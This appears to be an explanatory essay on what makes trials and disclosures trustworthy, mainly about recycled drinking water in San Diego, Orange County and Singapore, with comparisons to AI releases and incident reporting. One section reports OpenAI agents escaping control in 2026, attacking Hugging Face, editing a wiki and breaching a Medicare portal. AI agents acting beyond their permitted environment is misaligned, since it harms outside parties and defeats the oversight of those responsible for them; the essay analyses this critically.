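The city could have run a randomized experiment cheaply. Guests booked through a website, so staff could have randomly given half of them an early tour and put the rest on a waiting list, then polled both groups before the second group's visit. With about 300 people in each group, the poll would have had a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference. To test whether the tour also made people better at judging a plant's safety, staff could have shown both groups a week of real monitoring data and a week of data with a membrane leak, and asked which plant they would rather drink from.

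### San Diego in 2026

San Diego's full-size scheme had not yet supplied any drinking water by the middle of 2026. The City of San Diego's *Pure Water San Diego* (2026), a presentation from June, reports that the first phase was over 90% complete and would deliver water by the end of the year. It should reach 30 million gallons a day in 2027. The city puts the cost of planning and building this phase at about $1.76 billion.

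The design has changed since the demonstration. Engineers tested two extra steps at the small plant, ozone and biologically active carbon filters, and the full-size plant will have both. The water will also go to Miramar reservoir instead of San Vicente. Miramar is far smaller, so the finding that San Vicente would dilute the water by a factor of 200 does not apply to it.

A second phase is supposed to add 53 million gallons a day by 2035, which would bring the total to nearly half of the city's supply. The state will not approve the second phase without results from another demonstration plant, which the city has built at Point Loma. That plant was starting up in June 2026. It will run treatment for indirect and direct reuse side by side, which the city says no demonstration plant has done before.

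The Point Loma plant's first job matters more than its second, because the state could refuse to approve the scheme if the results are bad. The city is also reconsidering how much water it needs, what residents can afford and what the state now requires, and expects to finish planning the second phase by spring 2027. Residents who support reuse may not support direct reuse. Scientific American reported that nearly three-quarters of San Diegans were in favour of reuse, but that they wanted the water to go through a reservoir first.

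### Perth's trial

Perth, in Western Australia, went further than San Diego by putting the water where a full-size scheme would put it. From late 2010 until the end of 2012, the state's Water Corporation pumped about 2.5 billion litres of purified wastewater into a deep aquifer. The health and environment regulators had agreed the limits for the water beforehand, and the corporation reported that the water met them all. The state government approved a full-size scheme in 2013.

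By pumping water underground, the corporation could study how it behaved in real rock, while San Diego's engineers could only model how water would behave in their reservoir. But water is difficult to get back out of an aquifer, which is a good reason to settle the limits before a trial like Perth's and to watch the plant closely while it runs. Perth also had a visitor centre, so any change in public opinion during the trial could have come from the publicity, the test results or the city's long dry spell.

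### What makes a trial informative

A trial is informative if an unsafe plant would probably fail it. This requires the operator to say in advance what would count as failure. Otherwise the operator can turn almost any result into a success, by extending a disappointing trial until the figures improve or by deciding afterwards that a missed target was unimportant. San Diego could not do this with its main results, because it compared them with legal limits that it had no power to change.

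The trial must also resemble real use. San Diego's plant treated real wastewater for a full year, which is a much better test than treating clean water with a few chemicals added. But the first full-size plant will treat 30 times as much water, with new staff and without regular visits from important people. People tend to be more careful when watched, so the trial may be better evidence of how the membranes perform than of how well an understaffed night shift will maintain them in ten years.

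Detecting rare faults takes a long trial. Suppose a plant has a dangerous fault that appears at random about once every five years. A one-year trial has an 82% chance of missing it. Running the trial for 15 years would cut this to 5%, but a city short of water will not wait that long.

Engineers can cause faults deliberately instead of waiting for them. For example, they can damage a membrane and check whether the alarm goes off. An alarm that catches 80% of leaks will probably pass one such test, but it has only about a 1% chance of catching 20 leaks out of 20 (0.8²⁰). Engineers can run all 20 tests in an afternoon, as long as the water is going to irrigation and not to the drinking supply. This method covers only faults that somebody has thought of, so a long trial is still needed.

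Finally, somebody, preferably not the operator, must be able to stop the project if the trial goes badly. If the full-size plant will go ahead whatever happens, the trial is only a display, and staff have little reason to look hard for faults. The power to stop gives them a reason to look, though it doesn't make the measurements more accurate. It also protects people who are already exposed, which matters more in a trial on patients than in one irrigating grass.

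### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

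This is a sensible way to begin because mistakes with acne creams are usually less dangerous than mistakes with heart drugs, and during the first stage a doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. The trial also uses real patients, so the AI can't behave well just because it recognises an artificial scenario.

But 100 and 500 are small numbers. The table gives the chance that at least one harmful prescription turns up by each point:

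| If the AI writes a harmful prescription for | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 50 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 patient in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first 500 patients will almost certainly expose an AI that often makes harmful mistakes, but probably not one that harms one patient in 1,000. That rate would still harm many people if the service spread across the country. The table also assumes that the doctor recognises every harmful prescription, but a doctor who has approved 90 good ones in a row may not read the next one closely.

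Reaching a set number of patients also doesn't show that the AI prescribes well. If supervision loosened after 100 patients regardless of what the doctor found, a bad prescriber would advance as quickly as a good one. A stricter rule might let the AI advance only if the doctor had rejected no more than, say, two of the 100 prescriptions, and return it to the first stage if serious mistakes appeared later.

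The state could add deliberate faults by having testers pose as patients. A tester might mention a pregnancy late in the conversation and ask for a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy. The state would learn more about dangerous mistakes from fifty such cases than from hundreds of ordinary cases of teenage acne. The cases would also test the doctor, if the doctor didn't know which patients were testers.

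### Releasing a model in stages

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability, but gave it to selected organisations to let them find and fix flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside review by the research group Epoch AI (June 2026), found a real leap in exploiting flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It found that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

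On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026). The two months before this release gave defenders a head start, which was valuable even if Anthropic learned nothing from it.

However, the restricted stage was not a very realistic trial of the safeguards. The selected organisations wanted to protect their software and had little reason to trick the model into helping with a crime, while the public includes people who will try persistently. Good behaviour by the first group is therefore weak evidence about the second, much as a year of treating household sewage would be weak evidence of how a plant would handle factory waste.

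A more informative series of stages would admit users gradually, with some paid to attack the safeguards. Anthropic would announce beforehand how many successful attacks would delay the next stage, and someone outside the company would need the power to enforce the delay. The American government has such a power, as it showed when it made Anthropic withdraw two models that June, but nobody has published a pass mark that a developer could design a trial around.

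Companies also demonstrate their systems in launch videos and live events, where they choose the task and may have rehearsed it many times. Suppose an AI agent can book a complicated trip correctly one time in ten. If the company films 20 attempts, it has an 88% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). The recording would be genuine, and good evidence that the agent can sometimes book the trip, but a customer deciding whether to give the agent a credit card would also want to know how many attempts failed.

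## Disclosing test results and failures

Utilities that tell residents about failures are more likely to be candid, because admitting a failure can hurt them. A town with leaking membranes could send out an accurate leaflet explaining reverse osmosis, or promote its water as "purer than bottled", without risking anything. If it announced that a membrane had failed last Tuesday, it might lose public support or money, and its manager might be fired.

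How much a published bad result should raise residents' confidence that their utility is candid depends on how likely a secretive utility would have been to publish it. Suppose candid utilities publish 90% of their bad results and secretive ones publish 10%. A resident who initially thinks the local utility is equally likely to be either can be 90% confident that it is candid after it publishes one bad result. But secretive utilities also disclose bad results when a newspaper is about to report them. If they do so 80% of the time, and candid utilities still do so 90% of the time, such a disclosure raises the resident's confidence only to 53%.

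Silence is also evidence, but it accumulates slowly. If every utility has a 30% chance of a bad result in any year, one year without bad news lowers the resident's confidence from 50% to 43%, and ten such years lower it to about 6%. But a utility with an excellent plant might have no bad results to report, so the resident would also want to know what it had tested for and how often.

When a utility reports a bad test result or a failure, people should be less confident in the water, at least until someone fixes the fault. The report can also make them more confident that the utility is honest, which gives them more reason to believe its good results.

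### NDMA in Orange County

In 1999 California set its action level for the carcinogen NDMA at 20 parts per trillion (nanograms per litre). Officials expected that level to cause one extra cancer case among a million people who drank two litres a day for 70 years. Unusually, they set the level before approving a way to test for NDMA. According to Markus and Torres, Orange County's water district began developing its own test that autumn, which could detect NDMA at one or two parts per trillion.

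In 2000 staff used the test near the coast, where the district had long injected purified wastewater to keep seawater out of the aquifer. They found up to 150 parts per trillion in the injection water, and an outside laboratory confirmed the results in May. Staff also checked all the active drinking water wells and found two above 20 parts per trillion. Both wells closed on the district's recommendation. The district then issued a press release, opened a free telephone line and invited local reporters to discuss the findings.

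A newspaper report from the time, *Water District Closes 2 Wells Contaminated by Chemical* (Mehta, 2000), confirms the closures but gives different figures. It reported 32 to 35 parts per trillion in the two wells. A district official told the Los Angeles Times that the injected water had averaged 185 in late 1999, just below the level at which the state would have made the district stop injecting it. The article gave 150 as the highest reading at nearby monitoring stations. The injected water therefore looks somewhat cleaner in the district's own history than in its official's account in 2000.

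The dates differ too. Mehta reports that the district first found NDMA in 1999, while testing the aquifer for pesticides and herbicides, and that all 200 wells met the state's guideline that year. The two bad well results became public quickly, about a week after they came in. But the district had apparently had high readings from the injected water for about five months. Its reason for waiting was respectable, since the test was new and no other laboratory had confirmed it. Even so, residents might have wanted to hear that water with nine times the action level of NDMA was going into their aquifer, with a warning that the figure was provisional.

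The announcement was a real risk for the district, whose board was due to vote within a year on a much bigger plant. Markus and Torres write that the news "could have been a deal breaker". But the state was already surveying NDMA across California, and the closure of two public wells is hard to hide. Even a secretive district might have disclosed the problem, so the episode is good evidence of candour, but weaker than if the problem had been easy to conceal.

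The danger was also small. The state estimated that a lifetime of drinking from the worse of the two wells would have caused fewer than two extra cancers per million people. But nobody knew how long the chemical had been there, because laboratories had only recently become able to measure it.

The district's response is the most convincing part of the case. It worked with the sanitation district to keep the chemicals that form NDMA out of the sewers, and adjusted the treatment at its old plant until the water contained no more than 20 parts per trillion of NDMA. It also added ultraviolet light and hydrogen peroxide to the design of the new plant. Markus and Torres judge the episode a success partly because it produced "balanced stories" and no outrage. Residents had better reasons than the news coverage to be reassured, since an outside laboratory had checked the bad result and NDMA levels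 then fell.

### Dioxane and PFAS

The district soon found another contaminant. In early 2002 it reported the solvent 1,4-dioxane in nine of the 19 wells it had tested, at levels between 4 and 20 parts per billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9 O.C. Drinking Wells Closed*. The likely source was again wastewater the district had injected. The state recommended telling the public at 3 parts per billion and closing wells at 300, but the local suppliers closed all nine.

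The district had again looked for problems early and was among the first in California to test for dioxane, but it was slower to announce what it found. Clinton reports in *Costa Mesa wells shut down* that the first results came in early December, about seven weeks before most of the closures. Replacing the lost water nearly doubled one supplier's costs, to about $11,200 a day. Its manager said there was no health risk and explained, "We don't take chances with public confidence". The closures are therefore not evidence that the suppliers thought the water was dangerous.

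PFAS are a family of thousands of chemicals used in nonstick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. They barely break down, and researchers have linked some to cancer and other illnesses. Government orders drove much of the district's PFAS testing. Federal monitoring between 2012 and 2016 found up to 70 parts per trillion in the district's sources, according to the Orange County Grand Jury's *PFAS and Public Awareness* (2026), an investigation by a panel of citizens.

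In May 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its advisory limit for two common PFAS from 400 parts per trillion to 70. KPCC's *Water agencies shut down wells after discovering high levels of hazardous chemical* reports that Anaheim, one of the district's member cities, immediately closed two wells that were over the new limit. The city sent new samples to an independent laboratory, which found levels below 70, and prepared to reopen the wells.

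Using an independent laboratory was sensible, but retesting only the failures makes it easier for a bad well to pass. If a well slightly over the limit has a 30% chance of passing any one test, allowing a second test after a failure raises its chance of passing to 51% (1 − 0.7²). Averaging the two results would be fairer than using only the better one.

California ordered wider testing for PFAS in 2019. Orange County had 52 wells with reportable levels, more than Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties combined, according to the Orange County Register's *PFAS toxins found in drinking water throughout Southern California* (2019). A law requiring suppliers to notify their customers took effect only in 2020. LAist's *How Orange County gets PFAS out of its drinking water* reports that early that year Yorba Linda closed all ten of its wells and Anaheim closed 14 of its 19. By mid-2026,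 106 wells had been affected, and 53 were back in service with new treatment.

The county's purified wastewater does not seem to have caused this. The Register reports that reverse osmosis removes PFAS and that the affected wells were well away from the purification plant. The main suspected source is the Santa Ana River, which helps refill the aquifer. For much of the year, the river is mostly treated sewage from towns upstream. The recycled water was cleaner than the river water, so someone who worried only about the recycled water would have overlooked the more likely source.

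In 2024 the federal government set binding limits on PFAS in drinking water, including 4 parts per trillion for each of the two best-known compounds. ArcaMax's *New EPA rules on 'forever' chemicals in tap water* explains that this put another 40 wells over the limits, but that they could keep supplying water until 2029. A customer who read only that the water met every standard then in force would not have learned that these wells exceeded the new limits.

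The Grand Jury examined what 31 local suppliers told their customers in 2025. Every supplier's annual water quality report included the information the law requires, but only about 55% of suppliers had added an advisory about PFAS. Most relied on the district for public education, and the jury found suppliers' own online programmes limited. It concluded the water was safe and praised the district's response. Much of the jury's data came from the district, which tests the water for its member suppliers, so the jury was a better check on the reporting than on the measurements.

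The Orange County Water District's press release about the investigation, *Orange County Grand Jury Report Highlights OCWD's PFAS Response* (2026), repeats the praise but omits the finding about limited outreach. The district's leaflets also became more reassuring. In April 2024, the district wrote in its *PFAS Fact Sheet* (2024) that PFAS "have been detected" in the aquifer. By October it had added "in very tiny amounts (parts per trillion)". This is true, but the legal limits are also in parts per trillion, so the added phrase reassures readers without telling them whether the amounts are safe. The district would have told them more by printing the highest reading beside the limit.

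### Experiments on information

Information usually makes people more favourable to recycled water, at least in surveys. *Developing effective messages about potable recycled water* (Price, Fielding and colleagues, 2015) summarises several earlier experiments. In one of these, a 2010 experiment by Dolnicar and others, 1,000 Australians were more willing to use recycled water for most purposes after reading a simple description of the process.

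*Providing information promotes greater public support for potable recycled water* (Fielding and Roiko, 2014) reports three experiments comparing people who read brief information with people who read none. Those who read it were generally more comfortable with recycled water and, in one experiment, about twice as likely to vote for a scheme. They drank more of the water when offered some, although the difference could have been due to chance. Details about the pollutants left in the water sometimes produced mixed feelings, so a utility may be tempted to leave those details out.

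The effect of information differed greatly between people. De Koster and Achterberg (2015), in *Comment on “Providing Information Promotes Greater Public Support for Potable Recycled Water”*, reanalysed answers from 299 of the participants, who had first rated how comfortable they were with technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Information raised support by more than two points on a scale from 1 to 11 among those most comfortable with technology, but had no significant effect among those least comfortable. De Koster and Achterberg warn that a public information campaign could therefore polarise opinion. This might also help explain why Toowoomba's late information campaign did not win over opponents, though nobody tested it there.

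*Overcoming Psychological Resistance toward Using Recycled Water* (Hui and Cain, 2016) reports a September 2015 survey of 1,500 Californians, randomly divided into three groups. One group got no information. Another read that Orange County had a "toilet to tap" programme. The third read about the same programme without the slogan, along with a claim about how well the treatment worked.

| Willing to use recycled water for | No information | Told of Orange County's "toilet to tap" programme | Told of the programme and its treatment, without the slogan |
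|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| Cooking | 18% | 23% | 30% |
| Bathing | 22% | 36% | 43% |

Even after the most favourable message, only about one person in five was willing to drink the water. The middle group, which saw the slogan, was still more willing than people who had read nothing. With roughly 500 people in each group, the rise from 17% to 21% could easily be due to chance. If it was real, either dropping the slogan or adding the claim could have caused it, because the researchers did both at once.

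The favourable message was also inaccurate. According to the message, scientists claim the treatment "removed all particles, chemicals, pharmaceuticals, bacteria, and viruses", but Orange County's purified water contains small traces of chemicals, including NDMA. Hui and Cain also describe recycled water as 70% of the county's supply. That was the share from all groundwater, whereas Markus and Torres put recycled water at about 35% of what refills the aquifer. The people who became more willing to drink the water may have been left with a less accurate understanding of it. Hui told Water in the West, a Stanford University programme, that people react differently when the framing changes.

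The experiments mainly measured people's stated willingness, support and feelings, not whether their beliefs were correct. Even de Koster and Achterberg's analysis measured "knowledge" by how much people thought they knew and how confident they would feel explaining recycling to someone else, and a persuasive false claim could raise both.

Price and colleagues tested whether mentioning criticisms helps. In July 2011 they asked people in south-east Queensland about recycled water, then sent them different messages three weeks later, and 415 people completed both stages. Only the detailed messages raised support. The study also found tentative evidence that people trusted government information more after reading criticisms together with replies. However, a utility that chooses both the criticism and the reply reveals nothing, even if it looks candid. It would reveal more by publishing a criticism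 it cannot yet answer.

In a larger experiment under way in Sweden, Giebe and König (2026, *Preferences for Recycled Water*) plan to survey about 3,000 people and question them again five to seven days later to see whether any effect lasts. They will measure support, intended use and willingness to pay, so the results should show what persuades Swedes but not whether it helps them judge water more accurately.

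### System cards

Developers decide what to include in a system card. They can use it to explain a model, advertise it or reveal its failures, and many do all three. The most informative passages are those a competitor could quote against the developer.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) misbehaved, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 24 incidents it draws from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview. The other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for most of the incidents only because it documents more of them, so the count does not show that its agents behave worse than those of its competitors.

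Suppose one company's agents misbehave 20 times and the company publishes 10 of the cases, while another's misbehave 100 times and it publishes 5. A reader who counts published cases will think the company with fewer incidents is twice as dangerous. Companies would then have a reason to publish less. To compare the two, the reader would need to know how many tasks each company's agents carried out, how closely the company monitored them, and how it decided which cases to publish.

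The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by university researchers, gave developers an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers changed some of the criteria, which may account for part of the fall. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do. But the index mainly rewards publishing information, and a developer can gain points by publishing facts that do it no harm.

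System cards compare well with Orange County's disclosures on speed, because the developer usually publishes them on the day of release, before most customers have used the model. They do worse on outside confirmation. An outside laboratory could test the district's water for NDMA, but *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is based on very little information for many of the public incidents. A card may also describe how the developer fixed a fault, but customers can't be confident that the fix worked until someone repeats the test on the released model.

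### OpenAI's escaped agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical accounts of the attack on 26 August, though OpenAI did not disclose everything.

Another incident became public without OpenAI disclosing it. Starting in mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, outside researchers documented the edits and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". But repetition is important information because it suggests a common cause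 rather than bad luck, just as a second contaminated well suggests a problem in the aquifer.

On 9 September, Nolan reported that outsiders had found still more cases (*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). A week later OpenAI published six incidents, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest batch included two that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

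In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If the agent had leaked patients' records, the patients would have lost three months in which to protect themselves.

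| Event | When others heard | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| NDMA in Orange County, 2000 | About a week after the bad well results, about five months after high readings in the injected water | An outside laboratory, before the announcement |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Technical accounts in late August | Two research firms |
| Edits to DseWiki, from May 2026 | More than three months after they began | Outside researchers, before OpenAI's statement |
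| Breach of the Medicare portal, June 2026 | About three months later | The Australian prime minister acknowledged it |

A company may be slow to disclose an incident because its monitoring missed it or because the company kept quiet. If it kept quiet, as OpenAI did about the wiki, people have reason to doubt its next announcement. Orange County had both problems to some extent. NDMA may have been in its water for years before anyone could measure it, and the district then held back its early readings. But the district announced the bad news itself, whereas other people exposed the wiki incident.

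OpenAI's 19 cases are mixed evidence of its candour. It created the framework after outsiders embarrassed it, and even a secretive company might have done the same at that point. Fortune (2026) reports that Representative Pat Ryan said he and another congressman asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that it refused to answer. Still, some of the later cases might never have become public if OpenAI had not published them. If it keeps publishing serious cases after reporters lose interest, people will have better reason to believe it.

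OpenAI is hardest to compare with Orange County on corrective action. In September it introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This could help the company notice and disclose incidents sooner, but it does not by itself keep agents off other people's websites. The district could point to a lower level of NDMA. A comparable figure for OpenAI would be the number of times per million tasks that its agents left their permitted environment, measured before and after a fix and checked by someone outside the company.

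### Duties to report incidents

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Fortune reports that they have 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when it arrived, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

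Fortune also states that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. No federal law did, but California's frontier AI law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so thousands of unwanted edits to a wiki would probably not count. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

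Under these laws, the reports go to officials, who may keep them confidential. American water suppliers must also send their customers a water quality report by 1 July each year, and announce within 12 months that results for unregulated contaminants are available. That is slow, but customers can read the results and ask a neighbouring supplier for its results.

Deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident also favor companies that monitor their agents poorly, because they will have less to report. The deadline would not have started for an incident that OpenAI failed to notice for months. Water regulators reduce this problem by ordering suppliers to test particular wells on a schedule, as California did with PFAS. A similar rule for AI could require developers to check a random sample of their agents' activity each month and report the results, even if they find nothing.

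*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Without logs, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent misunderstood its instructions, followed a malicious message or ignored a rule it had understood, and each of these problems would need a different fix.

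### When full disclosure is dangerous

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

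Keeping the methods secret is reasonable because a criminal might use a published attack on encryption before banks and hospitals had replaced it. The news about NDMA carried no similar risk, since nobody could have used it to contaminate another well. But the secrecy also prevents most cryptographers from checking the claim, and both companies benefit from a reputation for building powerful models.

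There is still good evidence that the weaknesses exist. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency sells no AI model and would look foolish if the claim proved false. But the US government briefed it, so its confirmation may not be fully independent. Even so, the public knows more about this discovery than about the secret American framework for testing AI models.

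The reassurance that there is "no immediate threat" is harder to check, and it is weak evidence by itself because governments and companies would want to prevent a panic whether the danger was near or distant. It could well be true, because an attack may remain impractical even after a large mathematical advance. Suppose breaking a cipher used to take 2¹²⁸ steps and a new method takes 2¹⁰⁰. The new method is about 270 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years. If the companies could safely disclose roughly how much computing their attacks require, outsiders could assess that estimate.

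The companies could also commit to a full account before publishing it. They would run the complete papers through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and publish the string. When the papers came out, anyone could repeat the calculation, and a single altered word would produce a different string. This would prevent the companies from quietly revising their claims, though it would not show that the claims were right. They would need a hash function that their own discovery had not weakened.

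To test the claims, a few cryptographers with no stake in either company could read the papers in secret and publish a signed verdict. They could also generate new keys, small enough for the attack to be practical, and challenge the companies to break them faster than any known method could. Nobody could do that repeatedly by luck. Temporary secrecy could easily become permanent, so the companies should also set a date for publishing the methods. The cryptographers could postpone it if too many systems were still exposed.

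Both companies have moved their switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. Outsiders will be able to check much of this without learning the secret, because anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which encryption methods those servers accept.

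## Names, brands and reassuring symbols

A utility can lose public support by admitting a failure, but it loses very little by renaming its water, whether or not the plant works. Names still affect how people feel about recycled water and even what they think is in it.

### Testing names

In its 1997 survey, Orange County's project team asked residents to choose among five terms: recycled, reclaimed, repurified, reprocessed and purified water. Markus and Torres report that 71% chose "purified". The project was then called the "Orange County Regional Water Reclamation Project". In mid-1997 its committee renamed it the "Groundwater Replenishment System", which is accurate but doesn't indicate that the water comes from sewers. San Diego's 1990s scheme failed despite its attractive name, the "Water Repurification Project".

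Ellis, Savchenko and Messer (2019), in *What's in a name?*, compared 21 names. They told 305 adults at a farmers' market and a shopping mall in Delaware that people could drink treated wastewater, then asked each of them to rate six possible names for it from 1 (least favourable) to 5. These are some of the average ratings:

| Name | Rating |
|---|---|
| Pure Water | 3.74 |
| All Natural Water | 3.63 |
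| Advanced Purified Water | 3.30 |
| Pure Recycled Water | 3.11 |
| Advanced Purified Recycled Water | 2.85 |
| NEWater (Singapore's brand) | 2.82 |
| Recycled Water | 2.39 |
| Reclaimed Water | 2.35 |
| Reused Water | 1.93 |

Adding "pure" to "recycled" raised the rating by 0.72, and adding "recycled" to "advanced purified" lowered it by 0.45. Engineers and utilities mostly use names that rated near the bottom. A name's popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy, since "All Natural" rated second but does not accurately describe sewage that pumps have forced through a plastic membrane.

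The researchers then asked 907 people at a university's agricultural fair to rate the top six names. They first offered 453 of them a small cup of purified wastewater from Arizona, and 355 (78%) drank it. On average, the drinkers thought it tasted about the same as their usual water. "Pure" was the most consistently popular name, with an average rating of 3.76 both among people offered the water and among those who were not. The offer mainly helped "Eco-Friendly", which rose from fourth place to first.

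In Hui and Cain's Californian survey, by contrast, at most 21% of people said they would drink recycled water. Ellis and colleagues think it helps to see and smell the water instead of imagining it. That is plausible, but drinking a few mouthfuls at a fair is also a much smaller commitment than drinking the water at home every day. People also can't detect viruses, or NDMA at a few parts per trillion, by tasting the water.

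A name can also change what people believe about the water. McClaran, Behe and colleagues (2020), in *Recycled or reclaimed?*, randomly assigned 1,264 people to answer questions about either "recycled" or "reclaimed" water. Those who read "reclaimed" were more likely to think the water contained harmful ingredients. The odds of accepting the water for direct use were 1.41 times as high for "recycled". If half of people would accept "reclaimed" water, for example, about 59% would accept "recycled" water.

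In the Delaware ratings, however, "recycled" and "reclaimed" scored almost the same. This may be because the Delaware participants compared several names, while McClaran's participants saw one name and judged the water.

A name may have less effect when money is involved. In *What's in a name*, Menegaki, Mellon and colleagues (2009) described the same irrigation water to farmers and consumers as either "recycled water" or "treated wastewater". Both groups were more willing to use the water, or food grown with it, when it was called "recycled". But the name changed how much only the consumers would pay. The researchers suggest that disgust matters less in a business decision about crops that other people will eat.

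The studies used different names for the same kind of water, so differences in people's answers cannot reflect differences in safety. Preferring "purified" to "reclaimed" doesn't mean someone has learned anything about how the water is treated. The studies also don't show that a better name would have won over Toowoomba's residents, because none of them followed a town through a campaign in which opponents had their own name for the water.

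### Water from an aquifer

*Mitigating stigma associated with recycled water*, by the same three researchers, tested whether passing recycled water through an aquifer makes it more appealing. They gave people $10 and offered to sell them bottled water, spinach, lamb chops, cheddar and hot chocolate mix at various prices. The label said whether the producer had used ordinary groundwater, recycled water, or groundwater from an aquifer refilled with recycled water. For the lamb, this referred to the water used on the grass the animal ate. At the end, they picked one decision at random and carried it out, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

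They ran the experiment in person with 314 people in Delaware, then online with 1,106 people across the United States, who could also buy steak. The table shows how much the odds of a purchase fell compared with ordinary groundwater, calculated from the study's estimates:

| Sample | People | Recycled water | Groundwater from an aquifer refilled with recycled water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, in person | 314 | 46% lower | 6% lower |
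| Mid-Atlantic states, online | 546 | 38% lower | 19% lower |
| Rest of the US, online | 560 | 26% lower | 6% lower |

The researchers conclude that the aquifer removes the stigma. None of the figures in the last column differs significantly from zero once they allow for the number of comparisons. But the 19% could be real, so it is safer to say the aquifer removed most of the stigma. The 26% also narrowly misses the usual standard for significance after the same correction.

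They also report that people minded recycled water less when it was used to produce meat and cheese than when it was bottled. This evidence is weaker, because people also preferred the meat and cheese when the producer had used ordinary groundwater, so they may simply have liked products such as lamb chops more than bottled water.

Some participants also received marketing messages about recycled water, but these had no effect on what they bought.

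How much an aquifer adds to safety depends on how long the water stays underground and what the rock does to it, and the participants knew neither. They would presumably have been just as reassured by an aquifer that added arsenic, or by one that held the water for only a day. Some of the effect may have come from the wording, since the description of the refilled aquifer began with the word "groundwater". A utility that cites its aquifer as a reason for trust should publish the water's travel time underground and the test results from wells.

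Singapore's government openly gave public feeling as one reason for using a buffer. In September 2002, the environment ministry and the national water agency, PUB (2002), jointly announced that mixing purified wastewater with reservoir water would help people overcome a "psychological barrier". Their other two reasons were that American cities did the same and that the purified water would pick up minerals in the reservoir. Residents who read the announcement could at least tell the engineering reasons from the psychological one.

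### NEWater

Singapore calls its purified wastewater NEWater. It built an experimental plant in 1974 but closed it a year later because the technology was too expensive and unreliable. By 1998 membranes had improved, and the government began a new study. The government opened a demonstration plant at Bedok in May 2000 and ran tests there for two years, according to a history by the National Library Board (2009). The programme included a health study on fish and mice, which Meat & Livestock Australia describes as the first of its kind.

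A panel of local and foreign experts reported in July 2002 that the water was safe to drink and recommended adding it to reservoirs. The panel had also advised on the study it was judging, so it was less independent than a panel that saw only the finished data. One member, the American microbiologist Joan Rose, told reporters that people should be able to see the water quality data and compare it with what they were already drinking, according to Wastewater Digest's *From Toilet to Tap, Singapore Turns to Recycled Water*.

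The government promoted the water before formally approving it. At the National Day Parade in August, Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong led 60,000 people in a toast with NEWater. PUB announced the approval on 25 September. By then it had supplied more than 650,000 bottles and held seminars for 3,000 people. PUB said more than 98% of the attendees supported the plan. The government had also taken journalists to the United States and Britain to see water reuse and shown politicians and community leaders around the Bedok plant.

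In October 2002, a Forbes Research poll found that 82% of Singaporeans were willing to drink NEWater directly and another 16% would drink it mixed with reservoir water. Goh cited the poll when he launched the supply on 21 February 2003 (*Speech by Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong at the Official Launch*). The reservoirs initially received two million gallons of NEWater a day, less than 1% of the water Singapore used.

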